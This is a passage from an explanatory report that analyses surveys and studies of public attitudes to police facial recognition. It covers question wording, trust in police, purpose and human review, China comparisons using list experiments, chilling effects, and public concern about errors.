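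The answer format also matters. Ipsos asked people directly how they would feel about a van on their local high street, and 54% said safer. The Home Office had people pick benefits from a list, and only 23% picked feeling personally safer. People who would say they'd feel safer if asked directly may not think of that as a main benefit.

People can support the cameras and still fear where they might lead. Computer Weekly also reports that 66% of Londoners surveyed for Face Int, a company that sells facial recognition, called the technology a step towards a surveillance society. If that figure and Rowley's 80% are both right, at least 46% of Londoners (80 + 66 − 100) support the police's use of the technology and also see it as such a step.

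### Does distrust of the police explain it?

In *Live Facial Recognition* (2020), Ben Bradford, Julia Yesberg and colleagues reported on a survey of about 1,100 Londoners. People who trusted the police and saw their authority as legitimate were more likely to accept facial recognition cameras, partly because they worried less about privacy. The Home Office found the same pattern across England and Wales five years later.

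| Trust in the police | Share of the sample | Support police use of facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 8% | 81% |
| Somewhat | 61% | 72% |
| Not very much | 23% | 46% |
| Not at all | 8% | 30% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 51 points, far larger than the effect of most changes in wording. But distrust of the police explains less of the overall result than the gap suggests, because most people trust them. The rows imply that about half of those who did not support facial recognition trusted the police at least somewhat. If everyone who distrusted the police had been as supportive as those who trusted them somewhat, total support would have been about 73% instead of 64%.

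Even that calculation assumes that trust causes support. The technology could also affect trust, since someone whom police stop after a false alert may trust them less. Or something else, such as a person's general attitude to authority, could influence both answers. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Institutional Factors Driving Citizen Perceptions of AI in Government*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and colleagues showed 4,200 Americans examples of police using AI and varied which agency was using it. People clearly preferred a local sheriff to the FBI. Their views did not depend on whether the agency had the expertise and resources to use the tool well, though this ought to matter a great deal to anyone worried about mistakes. The sheriff and the FBI are both part of the state, so people who distrust "the state" may mean its more distant parts.

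In Britain, facial recognition has more public support when the police use it than when private operators do. TechRadar's *Why scrutiny of facial recognition needs to extend beyond policing*, by the head of Face Int's UK business, reports that 73% of 2,000 adults supported police use and 54% supported use by shops. The company has an interest in showing that people like its product, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. Participants in the London focus groups also tended to trust companies less than public bodies with their data, because they associated companies with profit. One participant feared what would happen if the government changed and started to treat people differently because of their race or beliefs. Someone with this fear might object to the cameras even if they trust today's police.

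The technology matters too, because people react differently to different tools used by the same police force. The focus groups had little objection to number plate cameras, ordinary security cameras or drones, and argued mostly about live facial recognition. In the Home Office survey, 81% found it always or usually acceptable for police to search a database for a suspect's face after a crime. That fell to 59% for using vans to look for suspects, and to 50% for officers photographing someone in the street to check who they are. People seem to be warier the more directly a check affects someone who has done nothing wrong.

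### Purpose, media and human review

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2024) found that support for government surveillance technology depends on its purpose, and British answers follow the same pattern. Acceptance was highest for terrorism, murder and sexual violence and lower for antisocial behaviour and fraud. It also varied by place, with 81% accepting surveillance in airports, 61% on high streets and 37% on residential streets. Acceptance at protests was 64%, slightly higher than on high streets, although critics think cameras do the most damage at protests.

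These results don't carry over to new purposes. A person who told the Home Office in January 2025 that the vans were acceptable for catching murderers did not agree to the government's plan to use the cameras for immigration enforcement. Under that plan, people could end up on a watchlist for civil matters, according to reporting that Biometric Update cites. William Webster, the surveillance camera commissioner, told the news organisation Liberty Investigates that ministers had not consulted him and that this use was outside his remit.

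Paul Brewer and colleagues (2022) linked Americans' attitudes toward AI to the media they use. Such links are hard to interpret because someone who already fears surveillance may seek out stories about it.

In nearly every British study, people want a human to stay in charge. In the Public First poll, 56% wanted police AI only to assist officers, with people making the important decisions, and just 6% would ban it. Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* describes a separate government-funded dialogue in which 58 people heard from experts. They felt far less comfortable without human oversight.

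The *AI+Policing National Citizen Consultation* (2025), by CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, reports that 54.9% trusted the police to use AI to support decisions, while 36.0% trusted AI to make policing decisions independently. The 19-point gap does not isolate the effect of removing the human, because the question also changed from trust in the police to trust in AI. An experiment to isolate that effect would have to keep the police in both versions and vary only whether an officer reviews the result.

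In an experiment in Japan, Naomi Aoki (2021) found that telling people that humans would still be involved in decisions about nursing care plans increased their trust. The effect may well be larger in policing, where a mistake can lead to an arrest, but it would take a policing experiment to find out.

People sometimes dislike automation for reasons other than surveillance. Ipsos found that 57% would be uncomfortable with a chatbot answering their non-urgent question to the police, and in the Sheffield study, acceptance was lowest for automating core services such as emergency calls. Someone who dislikes both cameras and chatbots may simply want to deal with a person.

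Participants also doubted the people who would check the software's alerts. One Londoner in the focus groups asked, "Can the human be trusted?", and others expected officers under pressure to defer to the software. London officers' record in checking alerts suggests these doubts were justified, so a promise of human review may reassure the public more than it protects them.

### Why acceptance is higher in China

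The best-known comparison between countries is *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), by Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel. They surveyed 6,633 internet users in 2019. In China, 67% accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. The question covered more than police use, so the answers also reflect how people felt about using their faces to pay or unlock a phone, which was already common in China.

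People in China may not dare to criticise a technology their government uses, so researchers test for this fear with a list experiment. They show one random group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". People say only how many statements they agree with, not which, so nobody reveals their own view of the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60% must agree with the sensitive statement.

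Using this method in China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) found that support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found more than 90% support for the Communist Party with direct questions, but 50% to 70% with lists.

Fear would have to account for 17 of China's 67 points of reported acceptance to bring it level with the United States, 19 to bring it level with Britain and 29 to bring it level with Germany. If people in China were as afraid to criticise facial recognition as to criticise the party, honest acceptance there would be about 42%, lower than in the United States or Britain but higher than in Germany.

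This is probably too large a correction. Objecting to a face scanner is less risky than objecting to the Communist Party, and people in China do object. In a 2019 survey of more than 6,000 people by a Beijing research centre run by the Nandu newspaper group, 74% wanted an alternative to facial recognition for proving their identity. List experiments can also exaggerate fear. Careless answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so if a fifth of respondents picked numbers at random, true support of 90% would look like 82%. Fear may explain a good part of the gap with America and Britain, but nobody can say how much, because neither list experiment asked about facial recognition.

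Some Chinese approval could be sincere but poorly informed. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) studied opinions of China's social credit system, a set of programmes that reward or punish people and businesses for their conduct. In a group of 750 Chinese students, support was significantly lower among those who were told how the authorities could use the system for repression. Telling students how it helped maintain social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had already heard this from state media. If students had been hiding their real opinions out of fear, reading about repression might have made them more cautious about criticising the system.

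Kostka and colleagues' figures are now seven years old, and newer surveys don't update them directly. Their figure for British acceptance was 48%, but the Home Office's newer figure of 64% isn't comparable because it covers only police use. The Home Office cites a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which around 70% supported police use in criminal investigations. On that comparison, British support has stayed level or fallen slightly. In the United States, Pew found in late 2021 that 46% thought widespread police use would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad.

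*Public Attitudes Towards the Use of Automatic Facial Recognition Technology in Criminal Justice Systems Around the World* (2021), by Kay Ritchie and colleagues, compared more than 3,000 people in Britain, Australia and the United States. Americans trusted the police less with facial recognition but were more willing to accept its use for tracking citizens and by private companies. A country can therefore be more distrustful of the police and also more tolerant of surveillance, even though within Britain the people who distrust the police are the least tolerant.

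### Whether surveillance changes behaviour

A person who gives a pollster a safe answer out of fear is experiencing a chilling effect. Researchers usually measure such effects by asking people what they would do. In the Home Office survey, 67% said that live facial recognition in a public area would not affect whether they went there. Another 17% would consider staying away or spending less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go.

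Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to say they might stay away, and people aged 55 and over were more likely to feel encouraged. A shopping street might therefore be about as busy as before but have fewer young and black visitors, and this change would not appear in the police log of faces scanned or in the shops' takings.

People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Most of those who say they would avoid a scanned area may be unwilling to walk an extra ten minutes to a station to avoid it, and others may stay away without having expected to.

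Observing behaviour directly gives stronger evidence. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jon Penney, examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Visits fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Reading the articles was legal, and the visitors did not know that anyone would study them. However, the fall doesn't show how many people stopped reading about terrorism and how many read about it elsewhere, and the surveillance had little to do with AI.

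Interviews can reveal behaviour that leaves no record, such as a decision not to hold a meeting. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe and found that fear of surveillance affected how they spoke, whom they met and how they took part in politics. The interviews are convincing evidence that these effects occur and can be serious, but they can't show what share of the population is affected, or whether cameras would have the same effects in a country where critics of the government rarely go to prison.

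Computer Weekly reports that a 2026 United Nations study also found a chilling effect from digital surveillance, "whether real or perceived". If believing that someone is watching is enough to cause this effect, the police can't prevent it by deleting face data unless people know about the deletion and believe it. A chilling effect would also not be evidence that surveillance took place. The finding covers digital surveillance in general, so it doesn't show whether AI adds to the effect of ordinary cameras or phone tapping.

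A police force could find out more by running a randomised trial. For example, it could announce a random half of its deployments a week ahead and the other half only with signs on the day, and have independent researchers count who passes on each street. Schneier and Penney worry most about the effect on protest, which this trial would still miss because the cameras might influence whether anyone organises a march at all.

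### Do people fear the errors that actually happen?

Public concern only loosely matches the known failures of facial recognition. In January 2025, police chiefs had known for months that the software for searching custody photographs was biased at some settings, but the public had not. Only 20% of people in the Home Office survey chose bias as a concern, and 19% chose unreliable technology. But 49% were worried about false identification, so people may fear being wrongly accused even if they think the software is usually right.

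The most common concern by far, at 68%, was that someone could misuse or hack the technology. This answer doesn't show whether people distrust the state or the technology, because it covers both. A respondent could have been thinking of an officer who looks up a former girlfriend, or of a criminal who steals the database. One focus group participant feared hacking because a cyberattack on an employer had exposed their passport and payment details.

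People also find searches of stored images more acceptable than live cameras, although the searches have the worse recent record. One such search led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest. In November 2026, HMICFRS found that safeguards for these searches were inconsistent, but also that the public generally supports their use. The Home Office survey's description may have increased acceptance, since it mentioned a crime-scene picture but not that the database includes people whom police have wrongly arrested.

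The ICO says its research shows that public support depends on the technology being accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy. If so, support should have fallen after the test results came out in December 2025. The Ipsos poll two months later still found 64% in favour of more vans and 17% against. This is a weak test, because the vans use different software from the searches and many people had probably not heard about the results. But the conditions people state in a survey have little effect if they never find out whether the police have met them.

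The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reports that only about 10% of people in England and Wales feel confident that they know a lot about how and when facial recognition is used. Many participants in the same researchers' 2020 focus groups in Britain had thought the technology was science fiction.

The Home Office figures don't show that knowing more makes people less suspicious. Those who had heard the most about police use included people over 55, who were more supportive than average, but also black people and graduates, who were more likely to be opposed. Black Londoners may know more about the cameras because they have more reason to worry about them.

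Accuracy figures may persuade fewer people than the police hope. In *Algorithms in the Public Sector*, Georg Wenzelburger, Pascal König and colleagues asked 2,661 Germans about software that predicts crime and software that predicts skin cancer, and varied how well the software performed. Acceptance depended much less on performance than on whether people trusted the organisation using the software and thought the problem was important. Some Londoners in the Police Foundation's groups did not trust statistics alone and wanted to hear about real cases in which the cameras had caught someone.

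Such stories could make the public more supportive without making it better informed, because people who hear about one memorable arrest don't learn how many people the cameras scanned to make it. Information about safeguards would be more useful if it covered failures too. A police force that published its wrongful stops alongside its arrests might lose some support, but its remaining supporters would be better informed about what they were supporting.
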